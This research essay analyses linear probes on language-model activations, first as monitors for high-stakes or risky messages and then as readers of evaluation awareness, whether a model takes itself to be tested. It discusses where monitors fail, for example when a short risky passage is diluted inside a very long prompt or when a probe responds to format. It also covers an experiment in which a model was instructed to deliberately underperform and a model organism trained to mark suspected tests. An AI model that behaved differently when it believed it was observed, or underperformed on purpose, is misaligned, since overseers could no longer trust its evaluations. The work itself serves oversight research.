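A probe trained on two classes estimates the log-odds that a message belongs to the high-stakes class. These log-odds measure the strength of the evidence, not the degree of risk. For example, a detailed account of a kitchen fire may clearly rate an 8 on the stakes scale, while a vague remark may leave it unclear whether the writer is planning a mass poisoning or something harmless. The probe should give the fire higher log-odds, although the poisoning would be far worse.

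The strength of the evidence that a message is high-stakes can still increase with how high the stakes are. If mean activations move steadily in one direction as the stakes rise, a message's position along that direction reflects both. But the activations might instead jump at some point between low and high stakes and stay constant on either side.

AUROC can't distinguish a probe that tracks the level of stakes from one that only separates high stakes from low. Suppose that stakes ratings of 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10 are equally common, and that two probes have Gaussian noise. The graded probe's average score rises by one point for each point of stakes, and its noise has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The step probe has one average score for all low-stakes messages and another for all high-stakes ones. The step probe's noise can be chosen so that both probes have an AUROC of 0.91. The graded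 probe still ranks a 10 above an 8 in 65% of cases, compared with 50% for the step probe. Even the graded probe is imprecise, since an error of 3.6 points is more than a third of the scale.

Neither team reports whether its scores order messages correctly within a class. McKenzie and colleagues had ratings from 1 to 10 but reduced them to two labels, and the Gemini probes had only binary labels. The closest evidence comes from calibration curves for the high-stakes probes. These probes usually underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels, and their calibration was particularly poor on the mental-health posts. The test data exclude ratings from 4 to 7, so the curves don't cover the middle of the scale.

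Raw probe outputs are often poorly calibrated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes ranked medical statements well by correctness but had a mean calibration error of 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, reduced the error to 0.135.

A graded test would need messages at every rating, including the ambiguous middle. With 100 messages rated 8 and 100 rated 10, the AUROC between them would have a standard error of about 0.04, small enough to tell 0.65 from 0.5. Repeating this for other pairs would show which ratings the probe can tell apart. The top of the scale deserves the most attention, because high ratings are rare and models may represent rare values coarsely.

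The messages at different ratings would also have to cover the same topics. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five models to separate broadly harmful requests from ordinary ones, then tested them on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched by topic. A pair might contrast deploying malware with analysing it during an authorised investigation. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

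The same probes scored the harmful request above its own partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. For example, if one pair scores 6 and 5 and another scores 3 and 2, the harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. The topic shifts both scores in a pair, so its effect cancels when we compare them. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models that Schwarz tested, so their activations did contain the information.

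### Risk as people rate it and as the model represents it

A risk rating combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is, and raters can weigh the two differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explicitly combines them in a four-level scale for harmful responses. A response with a moderate worst case is rated low if that harm is unlikely and moderate if there is a non-trivial chance of it.

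People also disagree about the same message. McKenzie and colleagues rated 20 messages from each test collection themselves. Two people's ratings differed by 1.69 points on average, and a person's rating differed from GPT-4o's by 1.57. If raters make independent Gaussian errors, each person's error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Using one person's ratings as labels would limit the measured information to about 1/1.5² = 0.44, however precisely the model represented the stakes. Averaging nine people's ratings would reduce the error to about half a point, but it wouldn't remove mistakes that the raters share.

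Comparing items in pairs can help check ratings. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI systems that act in physical environments, used two language models to rate hazards from 1 to 10. People agreed with the resulting order for 28 of 30 pairs. However, the two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, so this check left out the closest comparisons, which matter most for a graded scale.

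A model's own ordering of risks may differ from people's. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) had models compare harms two at a time and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to their choices. This gives each harm a position v on a single scale, such that

P(the model picks harm i as worse than harm j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(vᵢ − vⱼ)))

The fitted order agreed with the model's choice for 98% of the pairs. Each harm's position in this order could serve as a graded label for a probe. If the probe also predicted the positions of harms that people all rate as severe, that would be good evidence that the activations contain a graded quantity. However, a model's answers to explicit comparisons may not match how it represents risk in ordinary conversation.

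A risk probe can also measure the wrong quantity. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and the decision to refuse along separate directions. A probe trained to predict which requests a model refuses might therefore track refusal rather than harmfulness.

Some of the high-stakes probe's errors probably came from the probe rather than the model. It gave a high score to a conversation in which someone had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and a low score when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to judge the stakes, did better overall than the probe on its activations. This suggests that the model can distinguish some of these cases when the probe can't, though the prompt also lets the model do extra computation aimed at the question.

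### Averaging over tokens

A probe usually gives each token a score, and pooling combines these into one score for the conversation. Mean pooling averages them. Suppose that, at a fixed risk, each token's score has variance σ² and any two tokens have a noise correlation of ρ. As with identical neurons, the variance of the mean over L tokens is then

Var(mean) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/L)

If per-token scores each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average levels off at ρσ² as the number of tokens grows. At ρ = 0.1, averaging a thousand tokens reduces the variance about as much as averaging ten independent ones, and averaging three thousand reduces it hardly any further.

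In real text, correlations probably weaken with distance. If neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.9 that shrank by a factor of 0.9 with each additional token, a thousand tokens would be worth 53 independent ones, and that number would keep growing with length. But the topic and the writer's style often stay the same throughout a conversation, so some correlation is likely to remain at any distance and set a ceiling. Neither team measured these correlations, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

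McKenzie and colleagues compared six kinds of pooling. Mean pooling and two kinds of weighted average worked best, probably because judging the stakes often requires the whole context. One of the weighted averages, attention pooling, learns one direction to weight each token and another to score it. Using only the last token consistently worked poorly. Taking the maximum worked relatively well on doctor–patient dialogues, where a few specific words may determine how high the stakes are.

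The maximum works better for other tasks. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), it beat the mean at detecting made-up answers in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. In such answers, a few tokens can contain most of the evidence. However, the weights need to suit the pooling method. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions at the last token and then took the maximum over all tokens, the results were worse in all six cases than when they read the last token alone.

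### A short passage in a long text

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. They made the long prompts by surrounding requests with code from software repositories. An attack of a few sentences could appear at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

A simple calculation shows why pooling matters so much. Suppose the risky passage has 20 tokens, and attention pooling gives each of them 100 times the weight of a harmless token. For maximum pooling, suppose the noise is independent and Gaussian, and the threshold is set to give false alarms on 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts.

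| | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the risky passage, mean pooling | 2% | 0.002% |
| Weight of the risky passage, attention pooling | 67% | 0.2% |
| False alarms, maximum pooling | 1% | nearly 100% |

Mean and attention pooling dilute the signal from a risky passage in a long text. Maximum pooling avoids this, but random noise has more chances to cross the threshold as the text gets longer.

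The Gemini results show both problems. The table gives the share of long attacks each probe missed and the share of long harmless prompts it flagged.

| Probe | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 88% | 0% |
| Trained with attention, maximum at test time | 0% | 44% |
| Trained and tested with maximum pooling | 0.4% | 8% |
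| Maximum over windows of ten tokens | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The windowed probe takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window, then the maximum over all windows. Averaging reduces the noise before the maximum amplifies it. Suppose that risky tokens in the example above score four standard deviations above harmless ones on average. To limit false alarms to 1% at 900,000 tokens, a threshold on single tokens would have to be 5.6 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and it would miss about a third of the attacks. A plain average over ten tokens has about a third of the noise, so a threshold of 1.8 is enough and misses almost no attacks. The real improvement is smaller because neighbouring tokens share some of their noise.

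Training directly on long prompts worked slightly better than the windowed probe on these tests but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score. Starting from an attention probe, it produced designs that also use a maximum. The final design missed 5% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the long harmless prompts.

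A single technical term in a harmless text can still cause a false alarm. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that an isolated spike would count for less. They also penalised uneven scores on harmless training texts. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the method raised the share of harmful cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 36% relative to strong earlier probes. The improvement was much smaller on the high-stakes datasets, where messages have about 300 tokens rather than 3,000.

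Pooling also affects whether scores can be compared as graded readings. If token scores have independent Gaussian noise, their expected maximum is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 tokens and 3.9 for 10,000, so under max pooling a longer message tends to score higher at the same risk. Averaging can have the opposite effect. McKenzie and colleagues found that asking for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona before asking how to harass people there could lower the probe's score.

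### Choosing a threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted mix of errors. The weights were 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic.

These weights imply a judgement about harm. If a share π of requests are attacks, the expected harm per request is

π·c_miss·(miss rate) + (1 − π)·c_alarm·(false-alarm rate)

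where c_miss and c_alarm are the harms of one missed attack and one false alarm. Weighting ordinary false alarms ten times as heavily as misses is therefore the same as setting c_miss/c_alarm = (1 − π)/(10π). If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the weights treat a missed attack as about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

In an earlier version, the researchers weighted missed attacks at 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the windowed probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

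A threshold based on few examples may not deliver the intended false-alarm rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a minimum number of independent harmless examples for 95% confidence that the rate is at most α:

m ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − α)

The value of m is 59 for α = 5%, 299 for α = 1%, and about 30,000 for α = 0.01%. With a minimal sample, the highest harmless score is the only threshold that qualifies, and it may miss many risky cases.

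Gao tested this method on medical texts from the high-stakes benchmark, using 69 harmless examples to set the thresholds. With the threshold set to allow at most 5% false alarms, a probe with an AUROC of 0.945 caught 50% of high-stakes cases. The actual false-alarm rate was 1%, because the small sample forced a cautious threshold. The Gaussian conversion works well here, predicting that a probe with this AUROC would catch 47% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

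Checking a conversation repeatedly also raises the chance that it triggers a false alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, a harmless conversation with 20 checks has an 18% chance of triggering an alarm. This chance would be lower if the errors were positively correlated, as they probably are when successive checks cover much of the same text.

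### When risk is rare

Under the Gaussian assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 catches about a third of risky cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose it monitors a million conversations, of which one in 10,000 is risky. It catches 33 of the 100 risky conversations and raises 9,999 false alarms, 1% of the other 999,900. Only 33 of the 10,032 alarms, or about 0.3%, flag risky conversations.

A better probe, with an AUROC of 0.98, would more than double the number of risky conversations caught, to about 72, but more than 99% of its alarms would still be false. Reducing that share substantially requires a much lower false-alarm rate.

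The correct probability also depends on how rare risky conversations are. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the messages were high-stakes. A probe calibrated on such data might give a conversation a 90% chance of being risky, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one conversation in 10,000 is risky, and risky and safe conversations each look the same as they did in the calibration data, those odds must be multiplied by 1/9,999, which gives a probability of about 0.09%.

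### What a second stage changes

A cascade sends some conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier. Suppose this second classifier catches 90% of the risky conversations it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, independently of the probe's errors. The table applies these rates to the same million conversations.

| Design | Conversations sent to the second stage | Risky ones caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
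|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, 1% false alarms | 0 | 33 | 9,999 | 0.3% |
| Probe at 1%, then second stage | 10,032 | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Probe at 10%, then second stage | 100,063 | 66 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Second-stage classifier on everything | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but can't catch risky conversations that the probe didn't flag. Lowering the probe's threshold catches many of them but requires ten times as much second-stage computation.

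The assumption of independent errors is too optimistic. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions, the kind of prompt a probe is most likely to pass on. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless conversations it received, the share of alarms in the second row that are real would fall from 23% to about 2%.

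McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes and language models make partly different mistakes. Adding a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters to the probe improved the result, even though that model alone was worse than the probe. A cascade that used a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters for only 40% of the messages performed as well as that Llama alone.

McKenzie and colleagues send messages that score near the median to the larger model. This makes sense when half the messages are high-stakes, because the median then lies between the two classes. But when only one conversation in 10,000 is risky, the median score belongs to an ordinary harmless conversation. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.91, the middle 10% of scores would include fewer than 2% of the risky conversations, while the top 10% would include 73%. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend median routing for deployment.

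Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds of the Gemini cascade by starting with every request sent to Flash. They then return requests to the probe from the top or bottom of the score range, whichever adds less error for each Flash call avoided. One resulting cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though with considerable statistical uncertainty.

The order of the remaining alarms also matters when reviewers can't check them all. In the second row of the table, they would face 130 alarms per million conversations. If they had time for only 40, they would want to see the most serious cases first. A probe that separates low from high stakes but can't distinguish an 8 from a 10 could not put the alarms in that order.

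## Whether the model takes itself to be tested or observed

A risk label at least records somebody's judgement of a message. Labels for test awareness usually record only which dataset a prompt came from, although a monitor is supposed to estimate something about the model. Three different facts are easy to confuse here:

- The prompt comes from a test.
- The model's activations represent the situation as a test.
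- The model behaves differently because of that representation.

A model can treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, or take it for a test and answer as it would have anyway. Prompts from outside a benchmark can be tests too. As Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, people who try out jailbreaks on a public chatbot are testing it, but a dataset of real conversations counts their prompts as ordinary use.

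Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't settle whether it already thought so, because the question itself suggests a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, and treats their propensity to consider the possibility unprompted as separate. The two can move in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Output text alone therefore can't show how often a model takes itself to be tested, which is the main reason to look at activations.

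### Probes on an 80-layer model

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained mean-difference probes on all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with six training sets, giving 480 probes. In the set that generalised best, both halves of each pair contain the same question, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and differ only in the answer letter, which means "yes" in one half and "no" in the other. The direction therefore contrasts affirming that one is being tested with denying it.

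The researchers also used the probes to predict whether a short text in the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) came from a test or from deployment. They scored each text by averaging over its tokens. At their best layers, the six probes had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.83, and the yes-or-no probe reached 0.82. An AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3 under the Gaussian conversion, which is enough to catch roughly 15% of test prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best layers on the same dataset.

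Random directions had an AUROC of 0.52, prompt length 0.58 and the number of special characters 0.60. Neither length nor special characters alone can explain the result, but layout and topic still could, as some of the probe's errors suggest. For example, when real users asked for the least common values in a list of numbers, the probe scored the request as a test.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the probe to four datasets used to study deception, and it classified 37% to 100% of the prompts in each as tests. They suggest that models may already recognise such prompts as artificial. But a probe that reacts to structured text could give the same result.

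Labelling by source is still common. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a probe for the model QwQ-32B, trained on 280 items from SAD. The answer letters were balanced so that the probe couldn't rely on them alone, but the items are still labelled by source.

### How the signal changes with model size

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same yes-or-no pairs and the same SAD labels to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The distance of AUROC from 0.5 at each model's best layer rose with model size roughly as a power law.

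This measure treats an AUROC of 0.3 like one of 0.7, although at 0.3 the probe usually ranks tests below ordinary prompts. Taking the best layer also gives deeper models more chances to score well. The researchers excluded the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, and attributed the anomaly to earlier exposure to benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-20B, the peak score depended substantially on the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins, even though the template does not affect whether a prompt is a test.

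Model size has a weaker effect on what models say when asked whether a conversation is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify conversations as tests or real use. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. The best model reached 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people.

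The signal may also depend on different cues in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to explain such classifications. Below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. Near 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and most of the rest were inferences about the prompt's purpose or memories of benchmarks. Stated reasons may not match a model's computation, but an analysis of which words influenced the classification agreed with them. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the small Phi-3 Mini and 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. A higher AUROC in a larger model could therefore reflect a different mix of cues, not just greater awareness.

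### Six models and 16 pairs of prompts

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used 16 pairs of one-line framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to build a mean-difference probe for each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It then tested whether the probes could distinguish 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 100 real conversations in the WildChat collection. The labels again recorded only which source each text came from.

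Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. At some layers, particularly in the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5. The separation was already present in the Olmo base models, which had only learned to predict text, and grew after fine-tuning. Distinguishing benchmark questions from chat helps to predict text, so the separation in the base models could arise without the model representing its own situation.

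For Nemotron3-49B, the result depended on which tokens were used. At the last token of the prompt, AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards. Scores averaged over all tokens separated MASK prompts from real conversations from the middle layers onward, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, meaning that MASK prompts looked more like deployment than the real conversations did. A cut-off calibrated on a mathematics benchmark and a factual-question benchmark gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. The score therefore marked some benchmarks as tests and another as ordinary use, a reversal that I_AB, the information a probe recovers under new conditions, would not show.

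The researchers also had a language model judge how clearly the generated text showed awareness of being tested. The correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19 in any model or layer, partly because few outputs showed any such awareness. In Qwen3-32B, where the correlation was highest, the judge rated only about 5% of outputs above zero, so even a probe that ranked all of these first would have had a correlation of about 0.39. But the best random direction reached 0.13, so there is little evidence of a link.

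### A model trained to mark suspected tests

Donnelly and colleagues wanted each prompt's label to depend on the model, not on the dataset. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 fictional documents describing a family of models that add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed remarks about evaluation from the model's written reasoning but kept the marker. The result is a model organism, which is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study.

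The table shows how often the organism produced the marker under different system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. Every prompt identified the organism as a member of the fictional family.

| Prompts | No further statement | "Being evaluated" | "Deployed" | "Not being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
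| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The marker clearly responds to statements about evaluation as well as to the kind of question. Without such a statement, it mostly tracks the original model's awareness that a question looks like a test item. The organism produced the marker on 72% of prompts where the original model had remarked on this, compared with 17% of other prompts. Where the original model had inferred that the user intended to test it, the rate was only 11%, compared with 24% elsewhere.

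Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten probes on the original model, before it had learned what the marker meant, then applied them to the organism's activations to predict whether the marker would appear. Four were mean differences between contrasting framings, including the same 16 pairs. They trained the other six on sentences in which the original model had remarked on being tested. The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) just before the reasoning began, for the 16-pair direction and for the best probe.

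| Prompts | 16-pair direction | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added cues) | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Triggers (requests edited to hint at a test) | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Median | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The four contrastive directions had medians from 0.45 to 0.56. Even 0.66 means little, because when 12 neutral directions went through the same layer selection, the median of their 95th percentiles across the four sets was 0.69. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72, and one in which a copy of the model answers questions about the activations reached 0.63.

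The high scores on BBH probably come from the wording of its prompts. They begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.97. At the start of the reasoning, the 16-pair direction's score fell from 0.93 to 0.43.

A mismatch between the probes and the label could explain some of the failures. Framings that mention an evaluator may capture suspicion about the user's intent, which the marker doesn't track. But two probes trained specifically on remarks about test-like questions had medians of only 0.64 and 0.48. The probes also had to transfer from the original model to a fine-tuned copy, which may have lowered their scores.

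### Format as noise along the signal

Test prompts usually differ from ordinary ones in format, length and topic, all of which affect activations. The two halves of each of the 16 pairs are similar in style and length, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* argues that surface features are therefore unlikely to dominate the probe. Matching keeps format out of the average difference, but the resulting direction may still be sensitive to format, because the pairs don't show how activations change with format.

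Suppose that a probe's reading is

s + 2c + noise

where s is 1 if the model takes the prompt to be a test and 0 if it doesn't, c is 1 for a benchmark format and 0 for a conversational one, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table shows how well this probe separates s = 1 from s = 0 in different data.

| Data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All prompts in the same format, as in matched pairs | 0.998 |
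| Benchmark format for 90% of tests and 10% of ordinary prompts | 0.99 |
| Benchmark format for half of each | 0.75 |
| Conversational tests and ordinary prompts in benchmark format | 0.002 |

In the third row, format accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the probe's readings, and s for less than a fifth. The probe would still look nearly perfect to someone who checked it only on matched pairs and typical datasets.

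With a single format, the information I is 1/0.25² = 16. When the prompts at each s are split evenly between the two formats, format adds a variance of 1 and I falls to 1/1.0625 = 0.94. If format moves the activations exactly along f′, it acts like differential correlations with ε = 1, so reading more units could not raise I above 1.

If the overlap with f′ is only partial, other units can help correct the reading. Suppose one unit responds only to format, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting twice its activation from the reading removes the effect of format and leaves a variance of 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.1025, so I recovers to about 9.8. A probe can learn this correction only if format varies independently of s in its training data.

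*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An ordinary probe learned to separate benchmark questions from users' prompts of similar length. In such data, format and source coincide, so the probe could be detecting either. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite users' prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluations, but none of a set of conversational prompts from a benchmark. These results are much like the bottom row of the table. Rewriting users' prompts in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure, not style.

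Training on all four combinations of format and source reduced the 94.5% figure to 7.2%, and the new probe classified every conversational benchmark prompt as an evaluation. This suggests that the effects of format and source are at least partly separable. However, the conversational prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, and probably contain few signs of a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise MuTual. Both probes failed to classify any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as evaluations.

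Some evidence suggests that probes can detect more than surface form. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on SAD texts and tested it on rewritten versions of other SAD texts. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though the rewriting cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's own answers from 58% to 34%. The probe evidently works without the exact wording, but rewriting largely preserves a text's topic, which may still reveal its source.

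### One belief or several signals

A model may use format as evidence about whether it is being tested, so format is not necessarily noise that obscures an underlying belief. If a multiple-choice layout leads the model to represent a prompt as a test, a probe that responds to the layout is reading the model's belief correctly, even when the prompt came from an ordinary user. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify Devbunova's prompts, the best AUROC was only 0.62, and some otherwise good classifiers fell to chance because they relied on format.

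The model might also have no single graded belief that it is being tested, only separate signals for exam-like questions, implausible scenarios and suspicious users. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests were less affected by how a harmful request was framed. How well a model recognised tests when asked was almost unrelated to the strength of the signal a probe found in its activations.

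This is suggestive, but with about 35 models a true correlation of 0.3 could easily go undetected, especially since noise in the measures weakens the observed correlation. Differences between models are also weak evidence about whether a single model combines its cues. The organism gives more direct evidence, because its marker followed recognition of test-like questions but not suspicion of the user's intent.

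Varying the format independently of whether the model believes it is being tested would separate the two explanations. Devbunova varied format and the source of the prompt, so we don't know what the model believed. The organism allows this test because a statement in the system prompt can switch the marker on or off while the question stays the same. An experimenter could present the same tasks in benchmark and conversational formats, tell the organism in half of the cases in each format that it is being evaluated and in the other half that it isn't, and use the marker to check whether the statement worked.

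If there is a single belief and format only adds noise, activations should shift along some direction by a similar amount when the belief changes in either format, and hardly at all when only the format changes. If there are only separate signals, a direction that tracks the marker in multiple-choice questions should fail to track it in conversation. The statements would need varied wording so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting particular words. Both versions could mention evaluation, as in "being evaluated" and "not being evaluated".

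Testing whether the belief is graded would also require varying the strength of the evidence that the model is being tested. All the probes described here had binary targets. EvalAwareBench can add up to eight cues to a prompt, but Donnelly and colleagues excluded the cue that openly discloses the evaluation and used only versions with none, six or all seven of the others. Adding cues one at a time, or telling the model that 20%, 50% or 80% of similar conversations are tests, would show whether the probe's reading rises gradually with the evidence or jumps at some point.

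### What a score halfway between test and deployment means

A score midway between the averages for test and deployment could mean that the model is uncertain. Several other states give the same score:

- **A definite belief in an unusual format.** In the numerical example, typical tests read 3 and typical ordinary prompts read 0. A conversational prompt that the model firmly takes to be a test reads 1, and a benchmark-style prompt that it firmly takes to be ordinary reads 2.
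- **A mixed text.** Probes that average over tokens give a middling score to a conversation whose first half looks like a test and whose second half looks like ordinary use.
- **Both or neither.** A probe built from the difference between test and deployment subtracts evidence for one from evidence for the other, so strong evidence for both gives the same score as no evidence for either.

Evidence of both deployment and testing is common, because developers often monitor and evaluate deployed models. Telling the model organism that it was deployed hardly reduced the marker on multiple-choice questions, while telling it that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker. A model can also be observed without being tested, for example when a company logs every conversation. Separate scores for "tested", "deployed" and "observed" would be easier to interpret than one scale.

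A halfway score is also not a 50% probability. Calibrating the score against dataset labels gives the chance that a prompt comes from the test dataset, for one particular mix of prompts. Estimating the probability that the model takes itself to be tested would require labels for the model's belief. The organism's marker comes closest to such a label, but it is binary and stayed largely the same when the researchers sampled new answers to the same prompt. The belief may be all-or-nothing, or a graded belief may trigger the marker above some threshold.

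### Evidence from steering

Steering can show whether a model uses a direction, but not how precisely a probe reads it. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 59% to 16%. Steering along the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The model apparently didn't rely on these directions to underperform, which is unsurprising because it was explicitly told to do badly.

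Other results suggest that models do use such directions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering towards the test side raised the average score for remarks about being tested by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in Qwen3-8B, but by only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Nayan and colleagues changed the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks by steering three layers at once, while steering along random directions had no such effect. Steering a single layer in other models had very little effect.

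The organism is the clearest example of a direction that affects a model's behaviour without predicting it well. The 16-pair direction predicted the marker no better than chance on harmful requests with added cues, but steering towards its test side raised the marker's rate on those requests from 12% to 56%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0.2%. The direction may be hard to read because format, topic and other features also move activations along it.
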